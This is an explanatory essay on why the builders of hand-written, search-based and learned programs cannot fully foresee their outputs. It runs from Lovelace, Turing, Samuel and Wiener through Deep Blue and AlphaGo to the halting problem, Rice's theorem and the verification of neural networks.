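# Why programmers cannot fully predict learned and search-based systems, and whether this is bad engineering

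## What does it mean to foresee what a program will do?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly as written. Whoever writes the instructions for a pocket calculator knows almost exactly what it will do. Programmers can predict much less about a chess engine, which searches through possible moves, or a chatbot, whose replies depend on billions of numbers that no person chose. The engineers who build such systems know how they built them and can often say how well the systems will perform, but they usually can't say what a system will do with a particular input until they run it. Some critics regard this as bad engineering, like opening a bridge without working out how much weight it can bear. Others regard it as an unavoidable result of getting machines to do things that nobody knows how to spell out.

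People have argued about this since before the electronic computer, and they have often meant different things by "foresee". A toy example helps separate the meanings.

### One robot, three programs

Suppose a toy robot has to cross a living room to its charging dock. At each step it can go forward one square, turn left or turn right.

The programmer might write three rules: go forward; if something blocks the way, turn right; stop at the dock. This is a hand-written program, meaning that a person wrote each of the rules the machine follows to produce its outputs.

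Or the programmer might store a map of the room and write a procedure that generates sequences of moves, works out on the map where each one leads, throws away those that hit furniture, and picks the shortest that ends at the dock. This is a search-based system, which generates many candidate answers and picks one by a stated criterion. The programmer wrote the map, the legal moves and the criterion, but no route. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty moves, and the programmer has looked at none of them. If the map marks only the four legs of the dining table as obstacles, the chosen route may run underneath the table, which is a good answer that the programmer may never have pictured.

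A learned system needs no map. The programmer drives the robot around by remote control and stores, say, 10,000 camera pictures, each with the move that the driver made. Then the programmer writes a formula that turns a picture into three scores, one for each move, and the robot makes the move with the highest score. In the simplest version each score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

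The x's are the brightnesses of the dots in the picture. The w's are adjustable numbers, the system's parameters, with a separate set for each move. At first they are random and the robot drives nonsense. Training is the automatic adjustment of these numbers, and it needs an objective, a score that the process tries to raise or lower. Here the objective is an error: a measure of how badly the formula's choices match the driver's. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would make the error rise or fall, and then shifts the parameter a little in the helpful direction:

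new w = old w − (step size) × (rate at which the error rises as w rises)

After thousands of rounds of this, the error is much lower. Modern systems stack many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps between them, but training adjusts their parameters in the same basic way. Other systems learn by acting and receiving a score for the result, without examples from a person. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

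The robot's programmer wrote the form of the score, the objective and the adjustment rule, and collected the pictures. Nobody wrote a rule about tables, so whatever the robot does when it meets a table follows from the parameters.

People work in this roundabout way because they often can't write the rules down. Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (*Fortune*, 1964) quotes the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser on how a person picks out a pattern: "very often the basis of his classification is unknown even to himself". For example, anybody can recognise a table leg, but hardly anybody can explain how they do it in terms of the brightness of dots.

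### Exact, property and statistical prediction

To predict a program exactly is to say, before it runs, which output it will give for a particular input. A programmer can do this for the hand-written robot by tracing its path with a pencil on squared paper. In an empty rectangular room, the robot runs to a wall, turns right, and then circles the edge of the room forever, so it never reaches a dock in the middle of the floor. The programmer could have foreseen this but quite possibly didn't, even though the robot has only three rules.

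A property prediction is a claim that every output will satisfy some condition, without specifying which output the program will produce. The programmer of the search-based robot can promise that any route it returns will end at the dock and cross no square marked as occupied on the map, even with no idea which route it will take, because the program discards every route that fails. The promise depends on the map's accuracy, so a route may still be blocked by something the map omits, such as the cat.

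The learned robot has no step that throws away bad moves, so the programmer can't base that kind of guarantee on the code. The programmer can test the robot instead. If it reaches the dock in 970 of 1,000 trial runs from random starting places, it is reasonable to expect a success rate between about 96 and 98 percent in further runs. This is a statistical prediction, an estimate of how often a kind of output will occur over many inputs. The programmer can't tell from it which runs will fail, and it holds only while the further runs resemble the trials, so it may no longer hold if someone moves the sofa.

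Being able to make one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee being able to make another. Someone who can trace the hand-written robot's path through any single room may still not know whether it reaches its dock in every room of a given shape. Similarly, if a bumper switch cuts the learned robot's motor on contact, we can predict that the robot will not keep pushing against a table, but its route is as hard to predict as before.

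### Explanation and chance

When the learned robot drives into the sofa, the programmer can replay the run and list every multiplication that led to the turn. The list fully explains the turn but barely helps predict what the robot will do at the next sofa. Conversely, the 97 percent figure required no knowledge of the robot's insides. "Nobody can explain it" and "nobody can predict it" are therefore different complaints, though people often confuse them.

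A program can be unpredictable without being random. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, an early electronic machine. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a single new one. He used the program to show that behaviour can follow fixed laws that an observer has no hope of finding. But someone who had the program's text could have slowly worked out any reply with a pencil. How foreseeable a program is therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows and how much time the forecaster has.

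Turing also described the opposite case, a machine that draws numbers at random until it finds one between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 qualifies, so we can foresee the machine's answer even though its random draws are unpredictable.

Turing granted that it is always possible to predict everything a digital computer will do from its starting state and inputs. But the Manchester machine had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, and Turing expected the prediction to be made by another computer, fast enough to mimic the first. This kind of prediction amounts to running the program somewhere else beforehand. It can reveal the output before it matters, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to predict the output by thinking about the code.

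### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Turing was answering a remark that Ada Lovelace made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. She meant this at least partly as a caution against hype. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language of computing that supports her view, quotes her wish to guard against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers.

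Her remark contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the machine originates nothing. The second is that the people who give the orders know in advance what they are ordering.

Turing was cautious about whether machines could originate anything. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of Lovelace's day had given her no reason to believe they could, but this is far from showing that machine originality is impossible. He also asked how anyone can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher had planted. That is a fair question, but casting doubt on human originality gives little support to the claim that machines can be original.

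Turing wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he calculated in a hurry, assumed that two voltages would be the same, and forgot the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. These surprises are weak evidence, since he would have had fewer of them if he had been more careful. His better argument was that the belief that machines cannot surprise us rests on a false assumption, that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all of its consequences at the same moment. Working out consequences takes effort, and a person can know every rule of a program without having done it. The programmer of the circling robot was in this position.

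*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports Turing as suggesting that we can order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers we can't predict, but he was more careful. He expected his critic to reply that surprising us did the machine no credit, and he set that reply aside as part of a different argument, about consciousness.

Turing also proposed writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educating it, partly by signals of reward and punishment that make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He described such learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil behaves. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to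 have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing had taught one such child machine a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He expected learned systems to be opaque before anyone had built a capable one, so their opacity did not come as a shock to the field decades later.

### Samuel's checkers program

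Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program to play checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

Samuel programmed the rules of the game and a procedure that looked several moves ahead. The program scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a weighted sum, like the robot's, in which each term measured a feature of the board. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms. The program kept 16 of them in use at a time and set the size and sign of their weights itself.

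The program adjusted its weights by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated directly from the weighted sum of terms and one obtained by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave the higher score, the direct score had been too low, and the terms that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight. The program moved a term that repeatedly mattered least to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other repeatedly. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and took over Alpha's when Alpha had done well enough.

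Samuel did not let the program change one term, which recorded who had more pieces. He fixed it so that having more was better, and described it as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. Samuel set the goal, and the program worked out much of how to pursue it, including things he had not known. After 13 or 14 games in one series of tests, it had found that many of the starting signs were wrong, so that features which had counted for a player should have counted against, or the reverse.

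The results were mixed. Fairly good amateurs who played against the program partway through its first tests called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, drew on this program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He disputed the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that someone has not put in, and the reassurance people took from it that a machine must always remain open to human correction.

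Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that machines work so fast that this understanding would come too late to prevent damage. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His real example was checkers, where learning machines beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that could be quite unforeseen. He concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their maker. He drew this conclusion too quickly, because Samuel, who programmed the checkers player, had set its task and could still stop it or read its weights whenever he liked, even after losing to it.

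Wiener's article appeared in the journal Science in May 1960, and Samuel replied there in September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a fuller version of that sentence, which includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

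Samuel's claim seems odd because his own abstract, a year earlier, had described the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified". The two statements are compatible because "put in" can mean two things. If it covers everything that follows from the rules, including the weights, then Samuel was right, but he would have been right about any program that runs as written. If it covers only what the programmer knew beforehand, Samuel had not put in the weights, and his own paper is the best evidence against his claim. Wiener was mostly talking about foresight, while Samuel was mostly talking about origination, meaning whose purposes the machine serves and whether it has any of its own.

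Wiener came close to drawing the distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He accepted that the designer had "in one sense" built in the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no difficulty beating his own program, yet he lost to it rather consistently for a considerable period. This doesn't quite follow. A player could know every weight in the program and still lose because the machine works through more moves than a person can. Wiener also reported that Samuel was not an expert to begin with, and that he won again after a little instruction and practice.

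Clearing up the ambiguity doesn't settle the dispute, because Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about danger. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Long after Wiener's death, in comments on one of his own earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and accused those who followed Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". The accusation has some merit, because if all the purposes are the programmer's, so are the faults. But the bottle factory can still ruin its owner without a will of its own, if it follows an instruction whose consequences pile up faster than anyone checks them.

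### Minsky's hand-written surprises

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that programs can be hard to predict even without learning or search. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), he called the belief that computers do only what their programs tell them perfectly true in one sense and absolutely false in another. Several of his examples were programs whose rules people had written by hand.

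Bertram Raphael's question-answering program had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". It checked whether its stored facts already listed the object as a part of something or as somebody's property, so how it interpreted a sentence depended on what the user had typed earlier. If a user had mentioned that a chain is part of a bicycle and then typed that Dick has a chain, the program could interpret the second sentence to mean that the chain was part of Dick. This could happen even though Raphael had written every rule involved. In a large program with many such routines that can call one another, the author has only a rough idea of when any one of them will run.

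A program becomes harder to predict as people patch it. They add corrections without fully understanding the existing code, and at some point, Minsky wrote, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". When several people patch it from different terminals, none of them understands the whole program. Minsky objected to the saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to do because "there isn't any one programmer".

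Minsky did not consider this a defect of programming. He argued that a programmer often has no single output in mind and is content with any answer in an acceptable range. In effect, he was proposing property prediction as an aim of design, though he warned that holding a program precisely to such a range may be very hard. His simplest listing illustrates the difficulty. It is an eight-line program that finds square roots by a method he attributed to Newton. It starts with a guess R of 1, replaces R by the average of R and X/R, and repeats until R squared is within 0.001 of X. For X = 2 it reaches 1.41422 in three passes. Minsky pointed out that although each line is clear, it takes a mathematical analysis to show that the loop will end with an acceptable value. In the revised text of the essay, the last line mistakenly prints the leftover error instead of the root, which is easy to miss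 when reading the program but obvious when running it.

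## Why can the authors of a game-playing program not foresee its moves?

The rules of a chess program can be as easy to read as those of Minsky's square-root program, but carrying them out takes far more steps. Anyone can check three passes of the square-root loop with a pencil, whereas a strong chess program may examine billions of positions before it makes a move. Its programmers therefore can't predict which move it will choose, even though they know what it does at every step.

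### Searching a game tree

Chess programs traditionally choose their moves by searching a game tree. The current position is the root of the tree, every legal move is a branch that leads to a new position, and every reply to that move is a further branch. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. List every legal move in the current position.
2. For each move, list every legal reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on down to some chosen depth.
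3. Score the positions at the far ends of the tree with a formula that takes account of things like the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Positive scores favour the program.
4. Pass the scores back towards the root. Where it is the opponent's turn, keep the lowest score, because a good opponent will choose the reply that does the most damage. Where it is the program's turn, keep the highest.

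Programmers call this minimax, and KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, traces the theory behind it to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1928. Suppose that the program has three legal moves, that the opponent has three replies to each, and that the program looks no further than those replies. The scores, in pawns, might be:

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Score passed back |
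|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +3 | −4 | −4 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +6 | −1 | −1 |

The program plays B. Two of the three replies to A would leave the program well ahead, but a competent opponent will choose the third.

The program's choice can depend on a single score. If the formula had given the last position under A a score of +2 instead of −4, A would have been worth +2 and the program would have played it. Predicting the choice therefore requires scoring the decisive end positions correctly, and it is hard to tell which ones are decisive without doing much of the search.

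The program doesn't have to score every reply. Once it has found that B guarantees +1 and that one reply to C leaves it with 0, it can drop C and skip the other two replies, because the opponent can already make C worse than B. Shortcuts like this allow a much deeper search, but the tree is still enormous. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are more than 1,200 possible sequences of two moves, 1.5 million of four and 1.8 billion of six.

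Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, ran this kind of search on special-purpose chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives 200 million a second for the whole machine, compared with 2 a second for a human player. In three minutes, a normal time for one move in a serious game, a machine of that speed can examine 36 billion positions. A person examining two positions a second without stopping would need about 570 years.

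Deep Blue's programmers had trouble foreseeing its moves even though they understood how it worked. According to KQED, it contained no general innovation that improved much on techniques from the 1950s and 60s, and its success came directly from the number of positions it could consider. That account may understate the rest of the engineering, since Hsu called speed secondary in the design of the chips.

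### The imitation argument

Deep Blue's speed explains why nobody can follow its calculations by hand. It doesn't rule out that somebody might guess the moves in a quicker way, as strong players often see a good move at a glance. A short argument rules this out for anyone who plays worse than the program:

1. Suppose that a person could always predict, unaided and within the time limits of a game, which move Deep Blue would make.
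2. That person could sit down at a chessboard and, in every position, make the move that they predicted Deep Blue would make.
3. They would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue's authors could not play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So they could not always predict its moves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI, gives the argument in nearly this form. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reach the same conclusion by considering how Deep Blue was designed. They point out that if machines could do only exactly as they are told, the programmers would have had to store a move for every position Deep Blue could meet. There are far too many positions for that, and the stored moves would in any case have been no better than the people who chose them, none of whom could have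 beaten Kasparov. The programmers got a stronger player by giving up the ability to predict its particular moves.

The imitation argument is stronger than Wiener's claim that Samuel would have beaten his checkers program if he had foreseen its habits, because it is about foreseeing the moves themselves. Someone who always knows the program's next move can play that move without calculating.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the idea into a general theorem. He defined superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and argued by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which the definition rules out. He concluded that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take,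 even if they know its ultimate goals.

The proof has a flaw, because a person can make the same decisions as the system without being equally smart. They could run a copy of the system and repeat each of its decisions. Their decisions would match the system's exactly, but this would not make them superintelligent, because the copy would have computed the decisions. The contradiction follows only if we also require the person to predict without such help. Yampolskiy also suggested, as a rough rule, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. A program that plays random legal moves does not fit this rule, because it is very hard to predict even though it is very stupid.

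He limited the claim by granting that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. But his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" needs a separate argument. The programmer of the search-based robot couldn't predict its route, but could promise that it would not cross any square marked as occupied.

### What the authors can still predict

Deep Blue's authors could predict many of its moves, which is consistent with the imitation argument. When a player has only one legal way out of check, a beginner can predict the next move with certainty. If the opponent has just captured a queen and the program can safely recapture, it almost certainly will. KQED notes that Deep Blue also had a huge database of well-known openings and endgames, and its authors could have looked up what was stored for any position in it.

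A forecaster can be right most of the time and still play much worse than the program. Someone who predicts each move with 95 percent accuracy will, if the errors are independent, predict all 40 moves of a game correctly only about 13 percent of the time. In the other games, they will play at least one move that the program would not have played, and one bad move can lose the game. The argument therefore rules out only reliable prediction of every move in whole games.

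It also needs a game in which the program can play better than its authors. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. That person may not know which of several equally good squares the program will take, but the program won't find a winning line they had missed.

Yudkowsky points out that a program can surprise people even when it is less competent than they are overall, because it may search among possibilities that they find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising programs fit this description. If he is right, the imitation argument explains only a small part of the recorded surprises, because it applies only where the program is better than its makers.

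Programmers also have tools that this argument sets aside. They can run the program on a position before a game and record its move. This works best with a fixed search depth, because a program running on many processors under a time limit may choose a different move if the timing changes slightly. They can also stop the search halfway and inspect its scores, or alter the formula and see whether the move changes. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, a 1950 Scientific American article, already anticipated that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program, and added that the designer could easily weaken its play.

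Finally, the programmers know how the program chooses, because they wrote the rules for generating moves and know that it will pick the move with the highest score passed back through the tree. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast Deep Blue with a toaster, whose designer pictures the bread and how the heating element will affect it. Deep Blue's designers could not picture its response to a specific attack on its king, but they had good reason to believe that the response would tend to lead towards a win. Designers who train a system may not even know what criterion for choosing the training has produced.

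### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea, suggested by Campbell's comment, that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. In Vingean uncertainty, we become less confident about which actions a capable agent will take but more confident about the result.

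In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport. He also imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would predict the same move for both of them, the one that looks best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player helps him predict the result of the game but barely helps him predict the next move.

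Chess ratings allow us to put a number on this kind of belief. In the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's rating goes up after good results and down after bad ones. If one player's rating is higher than another's by d points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. For a 400-point rating advantage, the Elo formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. The calculation doesn't use the position on the board, so someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can make this forecast, but it doesn't help them predict the next move.

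Confidence about who will win comes from the gap in strength between the players. When their ratings are equal, each has an expected score of 0.5, and the result is as hard to predict as the moves. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match, in 1996, and lost the second by only 3½–2½. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect strong moves, but much less reason to expect to win the match.

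Being unsure about a skilled player's moves is also different from being unsure about a random process. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the forecasts of how the game will end are very different.

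Suppose that on every turn the spectator assigns a total probability of 2 percent to moves that look like blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 55 percent chance of playing at least one of them, and most of them really will be blunders. Deep Blue will play such a move only if its search rates it above every alternative. If the spectator sees a move they thought very unlikely, they should therefore suspect that it is better than it looks if Deep Blue played it, but expect RandomBlue to lose sooner after playing one.

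This explains how someone can hold both beliefs without contradiction. If the spectator could work out every consequence of every move, the probabilities for the moves would determine the probabilities for the result. Nobody can do that in chess, so knowing that Deep Blue chose a move is evidence about how good the move is.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without predicting how it will bounce, and asked whether gravity is a genius too. Another replied that the probabilities of the separate bounces are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but that to work out whether Kasparov will win, we need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probabilities of his separate moves. This seems right, and it is also the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

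A third commenter pointed out that we can predict a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, because it switches the heating on whenever that is needed to hold the temperature. This is a fair correction to any suggestion that only intelligent agents have predictable results and unpredictable actions. But the heating is hard to predict only because we don't know the weather or how many people will be in the room. Anyone who can read the thermometer can say whether it will switch on now. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what move it would make even though they could see the whole board.

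### AlphaGo's Move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, searched a game tree with guidance from neural networks, which are learned systems made of many layers of weighted sums. Google DeepMind describes one network that selects moves and another that predicts the winner. According to Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, the company trained the networks on 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing thousands of games against itself.

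The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, one of the program's lead researchers, explains the move. It was a shoulder hit, a way of pressing on an opponent's stone that Go players learn from a young age to play on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver recalls that some players were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

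Experts at the match struggled to judge the move, let alone predict it. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Fan Hui, the European champion, thought it odd at first, then changed his mind. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes him as saying that it was "not a human move".

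DeepMind's own staff were no better prepared. Marc Lanctot, who helped to build AlphaGo, watched from the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind the program very well. In an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Lanctot remembers that Baker was taken aback and paused, and that the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be. He was writing ten years later, but his account fits what reporters wrote in 2016.

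Google said after the match, in a statement reproduced by History of Information, that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This was an estimate, based on data about human play, of how likely a person was to choose the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. AlphaGo's search selected the move anyway, so a forecaster who relied on human habits would have missed it. The figure is also less exact than it sounds, because it depends on the program's estimates of very rare moves and not on observations of thousands of professionals in that position.

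The same statement gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. So humans can also find moves with such low odds.

The Daily Omnivore's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2024) quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with", and that the moves are much better than the creators could find as Go players. The second remark is the premise the imitation argument needs. The first is an exaggeration, because the creators knew the rules of Go, how they had trained the networks, and that the search looked for moves with a high estimated probability of winning. They could also examine a move afterwards. According to quest2realai (2016), Silver went back to the control room after the game and could revisit the program's precise calculations.

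AlphaGo's designers didn't know that it would win, either. Before the match it had won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs, but those programs were much weaker than Lee, so the wins were little guide to how it would do against him. Google described the 4–1 score as a surprise to everyone, including itself. Before the match, the designers were sure only of what AlphaGo was trying to do, so the usual account of Vingean uncertainty, in which designers can't predict the moves but can predict the victory, fits AlphaGo better after the match than before it.

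Human players have since become a little better at foreseeing the programs' moves. Silver says that they now regard a move like the 37th as reasonable, and Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found that human play had improved as people learned from programs of this kind. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. A Go expert could have foreseen many of its moves in the human sequences, but the replacements were unfamiliar until professionals studied them. Some are now normal in top-level games.

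## Does the theory of computation rule out prediction?

The imitation argument applies only to people who play worse than the program and have to work unaided. Mathematicians have also proved limits on prediction that apply to every forecaster, no matter how clever they are or how fast their computer is. These theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than people sometimes claim when citing them as proof that nobody can predict what an AI system will do.

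### The halting problem

Some programs finish, and others run forever, like the one that keeps the toy robot circling the edge of its room. Solving the halting problem would require a single method that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s that no such method exists.

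The proof starts by assuming that somebody has written the method as a program, the tester. It is then possible to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the tester answers yes, the contrary program loops forever, and if it answers no, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the tester predicts, so the tester is wrong.

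The theory of computation still allows many proofs about individual programs. For example, a mathematician can show that Minsky's square-root loop ends for every positive X, at least in exact arithmetic.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever outputs a negative number, but not properties of its text, such as whether it contains the word "if".

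The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. The article *Rice's theorem* uses the example of squaring numbers:

1. Suppose that a checker can infallibly tell whether any program computes squares.
2. Take any program A and input I. We want to know whether A halts on I.
3. Write a new program T. When T receives a number n, it first runs A on I, ignores the result, and then returns n².
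4. If A halts on I, T computes squares. If A runs forever, T never gets as far as squaring anything.
5. Give the text of T to the checker. Its answer reveals whether A halts on I.

Nobody has to run T, so this procedure always finishes. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for other properties if T ends with some other behaviour instead of squaring. (If a program that runs forever would already count as having the property, we check for the opposite property.)

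The impossible checker has to accept every program, always be right and always finish. Programmers can build useful checkers by giving up one of these requirements. A checker may answer "don't know" when it can't settle a case, or it may accept only programs of a restricted kind. A reply in the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Idris and Coq, programming languages that can enforce rules guaranteeing that a program will halt. These rules also reject some programs that would have halted.

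### Neural networks, alone and in a loop

Rice's theorem applies to hand-written programs as much as to learned ones, so it can't explain why a chatbot is harder to predict than payroll software. A neural network is easier to analyse in one respect, because a single pass through a fixed network is a fixed list of additions, multiplications and comparisons. It always halts, and the programmer can count the steps beforehand.

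If the network also has a finite number of possible inputs, trying every input would answer every question about its outputs. A picture of only 100 dots, each with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 10^240 possible versions, so this method is useless in practice. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, not the halting problem.

The answer is more complicated for transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, because they accept text of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether a method can determine if an input exists that would make a transformer give a particular answer. For some idealised transformers this is undecidable, meaning no method always works. For a broad class of transformers that calculate with numbers of a fixed width, as real computers do, such a method exists but may be extremely slow.

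Undecidability can return when a model runs in a loop. A chatbot produces one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that such a loop can carry out any computation if its memory has no limit. They used a simple machine that repeatedly reads two symbols, looks up a rule, and adds one or two symbols to the end of a string. With 1,857 rules, this machine can imitate any computer program. The researchers found instructions that made Meta's Llama 4 model follow all the rules correctly. They also got networks with random parameters to follow the rules, but only by training a separate translation between the machine's symbols and the network's.

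*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its working. This is compatible with Lewandowski and colleagues' result because their model reads a growing string through a small sliding window, while Qiao and colleagues' transformer has to process the whole text at once. The paper also shows that an agent, in which transformers repeatedly choose a step, carry it out and store the result with simple tools, can reproduce any computation.

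Therefore, no method can tell, for every prompt, whether such an agent with unlimited memory will ever finish. Real agents have limited memory, and a programmer can make one stop after 1,000 steps, but still may not know what it will have done by then. The ability to carry out any computation also doesn't make an agent reliable. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues with 1,300 arithmetic problems, the model GLM4.5-air got 73 percent right in a single response and 83 percent when it worked as an agent.

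### Checking a network case by case

Even when a method exists, it may take too long to use. Many neural networks are made of ReLU units, each of which calculates a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs zero if it is negative. A unit is "on" when it passes its sum on and "off" when it outputs zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give a tiny example with one input, x, and two units. One unit calculates max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and the network subtracts the second result from the first:

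| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x is positive | x |
| off | on | x is negative | x |
| off | off | x is zero | 0 |
| on | on | never | none |

The output always equals the input. To prove that the output never exceeds 5 when x is between 0 and 4, we can check each row separately. Each check is easy because the network reduces to a weighted sum once we know which units are on, and computers can quickly solve even large sets of linear equations and inequalities.

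Each extra unit doubles the number of possible on/off patterns, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ. Twenty units allow 1,048,576 patterns. Katz and colleagues studied experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allow about 2 × 10^90 patterns. They reported that simply splitting the problem into cases was practical only for very small networks.

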